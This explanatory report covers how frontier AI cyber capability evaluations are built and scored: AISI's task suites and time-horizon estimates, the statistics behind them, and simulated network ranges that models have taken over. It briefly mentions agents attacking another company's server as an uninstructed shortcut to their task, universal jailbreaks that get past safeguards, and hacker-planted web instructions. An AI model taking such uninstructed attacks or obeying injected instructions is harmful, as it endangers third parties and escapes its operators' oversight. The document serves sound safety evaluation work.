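# How AI cyber capability evaluations are advancing and what they tell us about risk from frontier models

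## What a cyber capability evaluation is and how a threat becomes a test

A cyber capability evaluation tests how far an artificial intelligence (AI) model can get in breaking into computer systems. The evaluator gives the model a target and a goal, such as obtaining an administrator's password on a simulated company network, and records whether the model succeeds, how long it takes and what the attempt costs. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model, and governments run them to find out what attackers may soon be able to do.

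Scores have risen quickly. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best models succeeded at apprentice-level cyber tasks less than 9% of the time in late 2023 and about half the time two years later. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes two OpenAI models taking over a well-protected simulated network in every completed run. What such a score means for safety is harder to determine and depends a good deal on how the evaluators chose and built the test.

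### Basic terms

The models being evaluated are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and respond to text with text. They read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words. Evaluators usually limit how long a model can work by setting a token budget, the number of tokens it may read and write in one attempt.

A model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a scaffold, which is software that passes the model's commands to a machine, returns the output to the model and repeats the cycle. A model that uses tools this way over many steps is called an agent. AISI raised a leading model's score on one set of cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points by improving the scaffold alone, so a score measures the model and scaffold together.

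A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in software or its settings that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. An exploit is a working way to use a flaw to gain access or control. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no fix exists when an attack comes. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and some tests measure only one. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, includes results from ExploitBench, which gives the model a flaw and measures whether it can build a complete exploit. A high score does not show that the model could have found the flaw itself.

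Safeguards are measures developers take to stop users from getting harmful help from a model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, running monitoring systems that block dangerous output, and banning accounts. Capability evaluators usually switch these safeguards off.

### Capability, propensity, uplift and risk

Capability is what a model can do under stated conditions. Evaluators have good reason to test it with the safeguards switched off, because this shows what an attacker could do with the model if the safeguards failed. AISI found a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, for every system covered by its trends report. Users can also cheaply remove the refusals from an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

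Developers can measure a model's safeguards separately from its capabilities, and the two do not necessarily rise or fall together. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model was more capable of carrying out attacks in AISI's range, but it was also harder to misuse in OpenAI's tests.

Propensity is how often a model does something harmful or unauthorised that nobody asked it to do. Three US agencies published guidance on this in October 2026. As The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, the guidance treats an action as "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. An agent's attack on another company's server is uninstructed if the agent used it as a shortcut to the task its operator set, but not if the agent was following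 instructions that a hacker had planted in a web page. Ordinary capability tests provide little evidence about propensity because the evaluator orders the attack.

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it. Measuring it directly takes human participants. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from biology, in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with internet search alone. Cyber evaluators often use a substitute for human studies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) distinguishes "uplift" risk, where the model helps a human attacker, from "autonomy" risk, where the model carries out the whole attack. The paper tests for uplift with capture-the-flag tasks (self-contained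 security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden string) and for autonomy with complete attacks in realistic settings.

The substitute is loose because the agent solves the puzzles alone. If it fails over a mistyped command, it scores nothing, though a person at the keyboard might have corrected the mistake in seconds. The score can also overstate the agent's value, because the agent may give no uplift to an expert who could have solved the same puzzles anyway.

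Risk is the likelihood and severity of actual harm. It depends on who wants to attack, what they could already do without the model, and how well their targets defend themselves. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker also has to contend with the developer's safeguards and monitoring, get into the network, and avoid or outpace any active defenders. AISI's simulated network had no such defenders, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in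 AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also observed that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so differences between a test and real conditions do not always make the test an overestimate.

### The stages of an intrusion

A cyberattack takes many steps, and a model may be good at some and poor at others, so evaluators need a framework that covers the whole attack. A common one, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages.

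In reconnaissance, the attacker studies the target's staff, machines and software. In weaponisation, the attacker prepares a tool, such as a document with hidden code. Delivery gets the tool to the victim, often by e-mail, and exploitation uses a flaw to run it. During installation, the attacker plants something that will survive a restart. A command-and-control channel then carries instructions in and information out. In the last stage, which Lockheed Martin calls actions on objectives, the attacker might, for example, copy files, encrypt them for ransom or damage equipment.

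Real intrusions are less orderly than this. The first machine an attacker reaches rarely holds what they want, so they collect passwords, gain administrator rights and move from one machine to the next, repeating the earlier stages inside the network. MITRE ATT&CK, a knowledge base of techniques that attackers have used in real incidents, breaks attacks down in more detail. Defenders use both schemes to decide where to spend money, since an attacker who cannot get past one stage must find a way around it or give up. Evaluators can use them to see which parts of an attack no test covers.

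### From a threat to a task

To design a test, evaluators first specify an attacker and a harm. The question "Could this model help with a cyberattack?" is too vague to test because the answer differs for a teenager, a criminal gang and an intelligence service. Zhang surveyed the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026 and found that their descriptions of cyber attackers varied widely. Magic, a developer of coding models, gave an unusually specific description of a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Amazon described a moderately skilled person with undergraduate-level knowledge of offensive cyber operations. Anthropic, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe a cyber attacker.

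These choices directly affect the scoring. Evaluators may count a task as solved if any one of five attempts succeeds, or any one of a hundred, and Zhang asks which of these matches the time and money the imagined attacker has. If a model succeeds in 3% of independent attempts, it has a 14% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 95% chance in a hundred.

Once the attacker and the harm are fixed, the evaluator looks for the part of the attack that holds this attacker back. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, approaches this in terms of cost. Some stages of an attack have needed months of expert labour, which has kept the most sophisticated attacks in the hands of well-funded groups. If a model makes those stages cheap, more people can afford them. The paper proposes tracking this change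 by re-estimating the cost of a "basket" of typical attacks as models improve, much as statisticians track inflation.

To choose which attacks to include, the researchers analysed more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with databases of past incidents. They selected seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI: phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a site with traffic), interception of communications, zero-day attacks, and two ways of abusing websites, SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

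They then looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages that took at least 10% of an attack's resources. Ten offensive security experts at Google assessed thirteen high-impact attacks from 2010 onwards, including the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. For each stage, the experts estimated the days of labour and direct expenses that a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the labour into money at a salary of $500,000 and calculated each stage's share of the total.

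| Stage | Case studies (n) | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The case counts appear to give the number of attacks in which each stage was a bottleneck. The percentages must cover a wider set, because four of them fall below the 10% cut-off and all seven add up to about 100%. The dollar figures can depend heavily on a single attack. Leaving out SolarWinds lowers the average for actions on objectives from $525,000 to $16,500, though that stage's share of resources falls only to 11%.

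The shares also limit the savings from help with a single stage. On these averages, a model that did all the weaponisation for free would still leave about 64% of the cost. This applies to the competent professional the experts had in mind. For a novice who could not have built the tool alone, the same model might make the attack possible. The survey does not cover that case, so its bottlenecks may not apply to every attacker.

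The next step is to build a task around each bottleneck. For a zero-day attack, Rodriguez and colleagues list several: discovering the flaw, writing a reliable exploit, striking before a repair arrives, keeping the flaw secret and choosing the right targets. Discovery and exploitation work well as tasks. The evaluator puts flawed software on an isolated machine, places a secret string (the "flag") where only a successful intruder could read it, and checks whether the agent produces it. Keeping a secret or picking a good victim has no obvious flag, so any test of this kind leaves out part of the threat.

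Rodriguez and colleagues took 50 tasks from the unpublished library of the firm Pattern Labs. Using private tasks lowers the risk of contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the test's answers. In some tasks the agent had to exploit a single service, in others to avoid detection, and in others to reach a broader goal on a simulated network. The agent had 30 turns per task, with one command per turn.

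Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 tasks. It passed both trivial tasks, which check whether a model can follow instructions, along with 4 of 8 easy tasks, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and attribution, 30% on developing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and about 6% on exploiting flaws. Many failures came from the agent using wrong command options or repeating small variations on an approach that had not worked. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough abilities, and that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale.

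That conclusion dates from early 2025, and the limit of 30 commands was small by later standards. In AISI's test of December 2026, the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted 15.4 hours and used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security. The comparison between skills also needs some caution, because Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the model may have done better at avoiding detection because those tasks depended less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. If so, the 40% partly reflects the format of the tasks. The finding was still useful because most cyber tests had concentrated on exploitation and paid little attention to evasion.

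The framework's final step is the least complete. Rodriguez and colleagues meant to combine completion time, success rate, the expertise required and the ease of repeating an attack into a "cost differential score" for each model, but they published solve rates and a chart of potential savings by stage instead. Estimating how far a given solve rate lowers an attacker's costs requires numerical risk models, which need evidence from outside the test.

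The tasks have changed as models have improved. *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, by Irregular, a company that builds such tests, describes a move from multiple-choice questions to puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, then to harder tasks on specific skills, and then to scenarios that chain many tasks together. Harder tests were needed because models had begun to score so high on the older ones that the results no longer distinguished them. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent can attempt a whole attack. Irregular has also started testing models on real software and hardware, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 63% on the easy challenges of this kind and solved none of the "Elite" ones. Realistic tests take a lot of work to build. AISI spent five months on its hardest range, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models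 crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that "it was solved the first time we used it".

### Who runs the tests and what waits for them

Developers test their own models and wait for the results before making some internal decisions. OpenAI, for example, describes a "blocking" evaluation of a model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) that it runs before any internal use. For cyber capability, the larger decisions are whether to release a model, to whom, and with which safeguards. Many developers tie these decisions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require protections they have specified in advance.

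AISI, founded in 2023, had tested more than 30 systems by the time it published its trends report. It gets access to some models before launch. It works with the NCSC, which helped review the design of its hardest range. After the December result, the NCSC told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments, so the audience for these tests now extends well beyond model developers.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It worked with AISI on the Kimi K3 assessment in July 2026, but its position has since weakened. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation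 and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House settled on voluntary tests of models' hacking ability in August 2026, but the official who announced this did not immediately say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The framework was still unpublished in September, so outsiders could not judge it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

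Private organisations do much of the remaining work. OpenAI and Anthropic both use tests from Irregular, which has a commercial interest in arguing for harder ones. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit, developed the method AISI uses to express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human. None of these outside evaluators can insist on seeing a model. The Associated Press pointed out that the large developers can limit the access of the independent firms they work with, or dispense with their evaluations altogether.

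## Testing single skills and converting the scores into task length

Evaluators usually test the skills an attacker needs one at a time before they test a whole attack. AISI does this with its "narrow suite", which had 96 capture-the-flag tasks by July 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the tasks test skills including vulnerability research and exploitation, web exploitation, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program behaves without its original code). Two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped AISI build the advanced tasks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that some of these require the agent to exploit memory errors, and others to unpack malware whose makers have disguised the code.

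AISI sorts the tasks into four levels by the experience a human would need to solve them. The counts below are for a 70-task subset that AISI uses to compare new models with old ones.

| Level | Human experience needed | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1–3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
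| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

The boundaries are approximate, and the labels are not fixed across publications. AISI's December 2025 trends report, for example, put apprentice level at less than one year of experience.

AISI gives recent models five attempts at each task and averages the results, so a model that finds the flag in three attempts scores 60% on that task. The average over many tasks estimates the chance of success on a single attempt. This is stricter than counting a task as solved if any attempt works, so the two kinds of score aren't directly comparable.

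### The expert-level results of spring 2026

No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later the best models completed most of them. The Decoder reports these average success rates from AISI's tests:

| Model | Developer | Expert-level success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% |

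The lower levels left little room to measure further improvement. GPT-5.5 scored 99% on practitioner tasks, and every leading model had been solving all the basic ones since at least February 2026.

The expert-level scores are based on few tasks. All four percentages are consistent with five attempts at each of 21 tasks, which would mean 75, 72, 55 and 51 successes out of 105. If those attempts were independent, the standard error on GPT-5.5's score (the typical size of the error due to chance) would be about 4 percentage points. But a model that solves a task once will probably solve it again. In the extreme case, where a model solves each task either every time or never, 105 attempts provide no more information than 21, and the standard error rises to about 10 points.

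On either assumption, the gap of about three points between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is too small to rank them, and The Decoder also places it within the margin of error. The gap of about four points between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 is too small as well. The top two models lead the bottom two by 16 to 23 points, which is about 2.4 to 3.5 times the standard error of a difference if the attempts are independent, but only 1.1 to 1.6 times in the extreme case. A task-by-task comparison would be more sensitive than these rough figures, since the models face the same tasks. The top two models were probably better than the others at this kind of task.

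A model's score can also differ between reports. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reported a score of 73% on expert tasks, from five runs of up to 50 million tokens each. The model scored 68.6% in the later comparison, and that drop is larger than the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Percentage scores are awkward for tracking progress over years because a rise from 50% to 70% depends on which tasks the evaluators included, and a score can't rise past 100%. Evaluators can instead compare the release dates of models that perform similarly. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. Evaluators can also convert the scores into a length of time.

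### How the time horizon works

METR introduced the conversion for software tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The paper defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It puts OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. This is how long the tasks take a person, and the model may finish much sooner or later.

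The first step is to give every task a length. METR pays software engineers to attempt each task, typically making about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR could not get usable timings for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. AISI relies more on judgement. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it timed human experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

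Next, the evaluators run the model on every task and record its successes and failures. They then fit a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. METR's original version uses logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the time the task takes a human, p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and log is the natural logarithm. Each model has its own fitted values of a and b. A higher a means the model is more likely to succeed at tasks of any given length, and a higher b means its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer.

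The horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses the chosen success rate. At 50%, the odds are 1 and their natural logarithm is 0, so t = 2^(a/b). At 80%, the odds are 4 and their natural logarithm is about 1.39, so t = 2^((a − 1.39)/b), which is always shorter than the 50% horizon.

How much shorter the 80% horizon is than the 50% horizon depends on b. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that in METR's data, tasks that models could complete half the time became ones they could complete 80% of the time about 14 months later, after the horizon had doubled twice. The 50% horizon was therefore about four times the 80% horizon. That ratio implies a b of about 0.69, which means that doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour would complete 80% of 15-minute tasks, 67% of 30-minute tasks, 33% of two-hour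 tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

AISI's procedure follows the same outline, but its May 2026 post gives no equation, so it is unclear whether its fit is identical to METR's. A METR research note also proposed a variant in which all models share the same b and differ only in a. Nguyen and Fithian found that this variant predicted held-out results better than METR's original on eleven of twelve measures. Which version AISI uses would affect its estimates, especially for models with few failures.

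AISI's recent work also concentrates on 80% success, while METR's best-known figures are for 50%. AISI stops each attempt at 2.5 million tokens, which particularly lowers the scores of recent models. A full statement of an AISI result includes these conditions. For example, AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in its suite.

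### How fast the horizon has grown

AISI estimates how quickly the horizon doubles by fitting an exponential curve to the best model's horizon at each date. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every 8 months, at both 50% and 80% success. In February 2026 it revised the estimate for 80% success to 4.7 months. Starting from Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes, the slower rate would produce a horizon of about 45 minutes after one year and about two hours after two years. The faster rate would produce about 94 minutes after one year and about nine hours after two.

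The doubling times of 8 months and 4.7 months come from trends that cover different periods. The November trend began in early 2023, when the 50% horizon was less than ten minutes by AISI's estimate, and AISI described 8 months as an upper bound on the doubling time. The February trend begins in late 2024, when developers started releasing "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. Leaving out the slower early years would shorten the doubling time even if nothing had changed since November, so the drop from 8 months to 4.7 does not show that progress nearly doubled in speed within three months.

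AISI checked whether the faster estimate depended on any one model by leaving out one model at a time. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to annual growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times. This is reassuring about the choice of models, but it does not test the choice of tasks or the human times assigned to them.

### Where the scale runs out

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, and the suite could no longer measure them properly. Its longest task takes a human 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

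A logistic curve can show where success begins to fall only if the model fails some tasks. If a model hardly ever fails, curves that put its 80% horizon at 12 hours, 50 hours or 500 hours may fit the data almost equally well. AISI therefore reports very large upper error bars for both models. With no token limit, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate horizons. The limit keeps the measure usable, but AISI's *More compute, more capability* warns that such limits also affect how fast progress appears.

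Six tasks would be too few to measure reliability even without this problem. Suppose a model always solved 80% of cyber tasks of eight hours or more and always failed the rest. It would have a 26% chance of solving all six in AISI's suite. A model that could solve only 61% of such tasks would have a 5% chance. A perfect score on the long tasks is therefore good evidence that a model can do work of this length, but weak evidence of how reliably it would do other such work.

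The human times are also least certain for the six longest tasks, because AISI has only a few timings for them. If every human time in the suite were too high by the same factor, all the horizons would be too long, but the doubling time would be unaffected. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time as well. Suppose experts need 30 minutes for tasks AISI rates at 30 minutes, but only four hours for tasks it rates at eight. A model that progressed from the first group to the second would have doubled its horizon three times, but AISI would have counted four doublings. A measured doubling time of 4.7 months would then really be about 6.3 months.

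Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's 228 software tasks and estimated how hard each was for AI. Difficulty rose with human time overall but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Cyber tasks may not follow this pattern. If they do, a horizon such as Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes lies in the range where difficulty barely rises, and some of the rapid growth around that level required little improvement in ability.

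METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes its expanded task suite as nearly saturated and calls for longer tasks. By late November 2026, AISI had published no newer time-horizon estimate on its blog. The Jakarta Post reported that AISI described "striking" progress since April in December, but this referred to its simulated networks, and no published doubling time covers it.

### Independent estimates

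Other researchers have applied METR's method to cyber tasks, which gives some check on AISI's results. *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), an early attempt, combined five sets of tasks. It found a doubling time of about 5 months and a 50% horizon of only 6 minutes for the best models of mid-2025. Peters acknowledged limitations, including that the evaluations were single-shot. The work led him to form Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, as he recounts in *3 months career transition into ai safety research software engineering*.

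Lyptus published a larger study in 2026, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. It also reports that, with two million tokens per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had 50% horizons of roughly three hours.

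| Estimate | Success rate | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 (cyber) | 50% and 80% | From early 2023 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 (cyber) | 80% | From late 2024 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus (cyber) | 50% | From 2019 | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus (cyber) | 50% | From 2024 | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| Kwa and colleagues (mostly software) | 50% | From 2019 | 7 months | 3.3 times |
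| AISI's calculation from METR's results (software) | 80% | From late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

Lyptus's estimated growth rate since 2024 is lower than AISI's, but both groups found that recent growth was faster than the longer trend. Lyptus's result is partly independent confirmation because it used different tasks and experts, but both groups used METR's method and would share any fault in it.

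The horizons agree less well than the growth rates. Lyptus's three hours at 50% success cannot be compared directly with AISI's 16 minutes at 80%, because the success rates differ and AISI's figure is for an older model. In METR's software data, the 50% horizon is four times the 80% horizon. If that ratio also held for cyber tasks, Lyptus's three hours would become about 45 minutes at 80% success. Horizons also depend on token limits. When Lyptus gave GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million, its horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, which equals ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus found.

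The choice of people to time can have a similar effect. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used a March 2025 hacking competition in which 3,994 human teams solved at least one challenge. The competing AI agents had a 50% horizon of about one hour, measured against the effort of a median participant. Peters's estimate a few months later was a tenth of that. The tasks and agents also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause, but a horizon in minutes means little without a description of the people timed.

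AISI knows most of these problems and still uses the measure. It argues that time horizons measure autonomy in a way that lets it draw trends, and that human timings are a more objective guide to difficulty than the alternatives. It also points out that rapid growth appears across different models, methods and independent data. This is a fair defence for AISI's purpose of telling the government and the NCSC roughly how quickly to prepare. Every estimate in the table is under ten months, and none of the known errors looks large enough to turn months into many years. The measure is much less suited to predicting when a model will acquire a particular ability, and AISI says its curve is neither a forecast nor a fixed law.

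### Skills that a single number hides

A time horizon combines all the skills in a suite into one figure, but models improve at different skills at different rates. Irregular scores three areas separately in its Atomic Challenges, a set of 22 well-defined tasks. The table shows the average success rates Irregular reported for two OpenAI models.

| Area | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
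| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It averaged 100% in the first two areas, so the two challenges it never solved must both involve evasion, the skill of getting past defences unnoticed. The newer model had reached the maximum score in the other areas but had barely improved at evasion. An overall average would have shown moderate progress and hidden this difference.

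Part of that difference may arise because Irregular's evasion tasks are harder than its others. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best at avoiding detection in Google DeepMind's tests, so models do not necessarily learn evasion last. Irregular's result still matters for anyone using horizons to judge risk, because an attacker facing an alert security team would need evasion, and AISI does not name it among the skills when describing its narrow suite.

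A model may also be good at separate skills but unable to combine them. GPT-5.3 Codex, which had a three-hour horizon in Lyptus's study, did well on individual tasks in Irregular's *Model Evaluation* but completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Its performance fell when a task required prolonged coordination or well-timed decisions.

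## Testing whole intrusions on simulated networks

Evaluators test whether a model can combine its skills by putting it on a cyber range with only a starting point and a final goal, such as control of every machine. The model has to work out the steps in between.

Attacking a simulated network takes more planning than solving a single puzzle, where the agent knows that the program in front of it has a flaw. The agent has to choose which machines to attack, keep track of where each stolen password might work, and decide when to abandon a route that isn't working.

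Completing a whole intrusion also requires recovering from mistakes. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent has a 95% chance of succeeding at each. With one try per step, it would complete the attack only 19% of the time. Raising its success rate to 98% per step would bring that to 52%. But if the agent stayed at 95% and could notice each failure and try once more, it would finish 92% of the time. Retrying helps less in practice, because an agent that has misunderstood a problem will often fail again for the same reason, but noticing errors can still get an agent much further than a small gain in skill.

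### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI reported results from two ranges in the spring of 2026. The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines and has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports AISI's estimate that human experts would need around 20 hours to complete it, longer than for any task in AISI's narrow suite. Cooling Tower has only 7 steps, in which the agent has to get through an ordinary IT network to reach an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs power plants and factories.

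AISI planted the weaknesses in these ranges itself, so it knows the route and can divide it into steps. It scores a model by how many attempts reach the end and by the average number of steps completed. The average shows whether models that never finish are getting closer. However, it counts every step equally, though one may take an expert minutes and another hours. A range with more steps is also not necessarily harder, since models completed the 32 steps of The Last Ones before any model completed the 7 steps of Cooling Tower.

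Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit AISI sets when measuring time horizons. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached 100 million tokens.

| AISI report | Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Never completed | Never completed |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts | Never completed |
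| 30 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | Never completed |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (newer checkpoint) | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |

Opus 4.6, the best of the earlier models, averaged 16 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten runs. If a completed run counts as 32 steps, the seven failed runs averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6, so most of the rise in the average came from the three completed runs. A few hard steps near the middle of the range would produce this pattern if agents either stopped there or went on to the end, but the averages alone are not enough to confirm this.

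The range also showed a difference between models that had not appeared on easier tests. The Decoder reports that Mythos Preview was in the same top group as Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3 Codex on AISI's apprentice and non-expert puzzles. An evaluator with only those scores would have had little reason to expect that one of the four could take over a network.

GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones. AISI's first report on it gave two completed runs out of ten, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Digital Today dates that report to 30 April. In May, AISI gave three out of ten. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so neither count is enough to distinguish GPT-5.5's performance from Mythos Preview's first result. AISI concluded that rapid progress was not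 confined to one family of models.

The newer Mythos Preview result came from a later checkpoint, or version, of the model, which completed six runs on The Last Ones, up from three. If the two checkpoints were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The later checkpoint also completed three runs on Cooling Tower, a range no model had finished before, which makes a real improvement more likely. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can change AISI's estimate of what the best systems can do. A developer that tests an early checkpoint and releases a later one could therefore underestimate the model it is releasing.

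Cooling Tower also illustrates a weakness of chained tests. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the IT part of the range and never reached the industrial equipment, so its failure gave no information about whether it could attack such equipment. To learn that from a range, evaluators must either wait for a model that gets through the earlier steps or start the agent further into the network.

AISI said the completed runs showed that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once someone had given it access. Neither range had active defenders or defensive software, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. An agent could scan every machine or try one password after another, which on a real network might lead a security team to disconnect it. AISI therefore could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.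 Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reports that AISI planned to simulate hardened networks next, with software that detects attacks on individual machines and with responders acting in real time.

### Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, appeared in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with help from the American security company SpecterOps, based the range's defences on an analysis of likely threats, put the design through a security review and deliberately left no route to the goal. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another outlet's summary,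 says that the NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route.

When a model fails on The Last Ones, AISI knows that a better attacker could have succeeded, because the range has a planted route. Zero Energy has no planted route, so a model may fail because there was nothing to find. Failures on such a range become informative only after another attacker has got through. Success on one is stronger evidence than success on a range with planted weaknesses, because the agent has found something that the designers did not put there.

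The network has three parts: corporate, management, and research and development. Each is a separate "forest" in Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's users, computers and permissions. Separate forests have their own administrators, so taking over one does not automatically give an attacker the others. Help Net Security lists some of the protections:

- single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many services and lets the company control access centrally
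- a dedicated workstation for administrators, which keeps their powerful accounts off everyday machines
- signed or encrypted internal traffic, which makes it harder to alter or read messages on the network
- endpoint protection, which is software that watches individual machines for malicious activity

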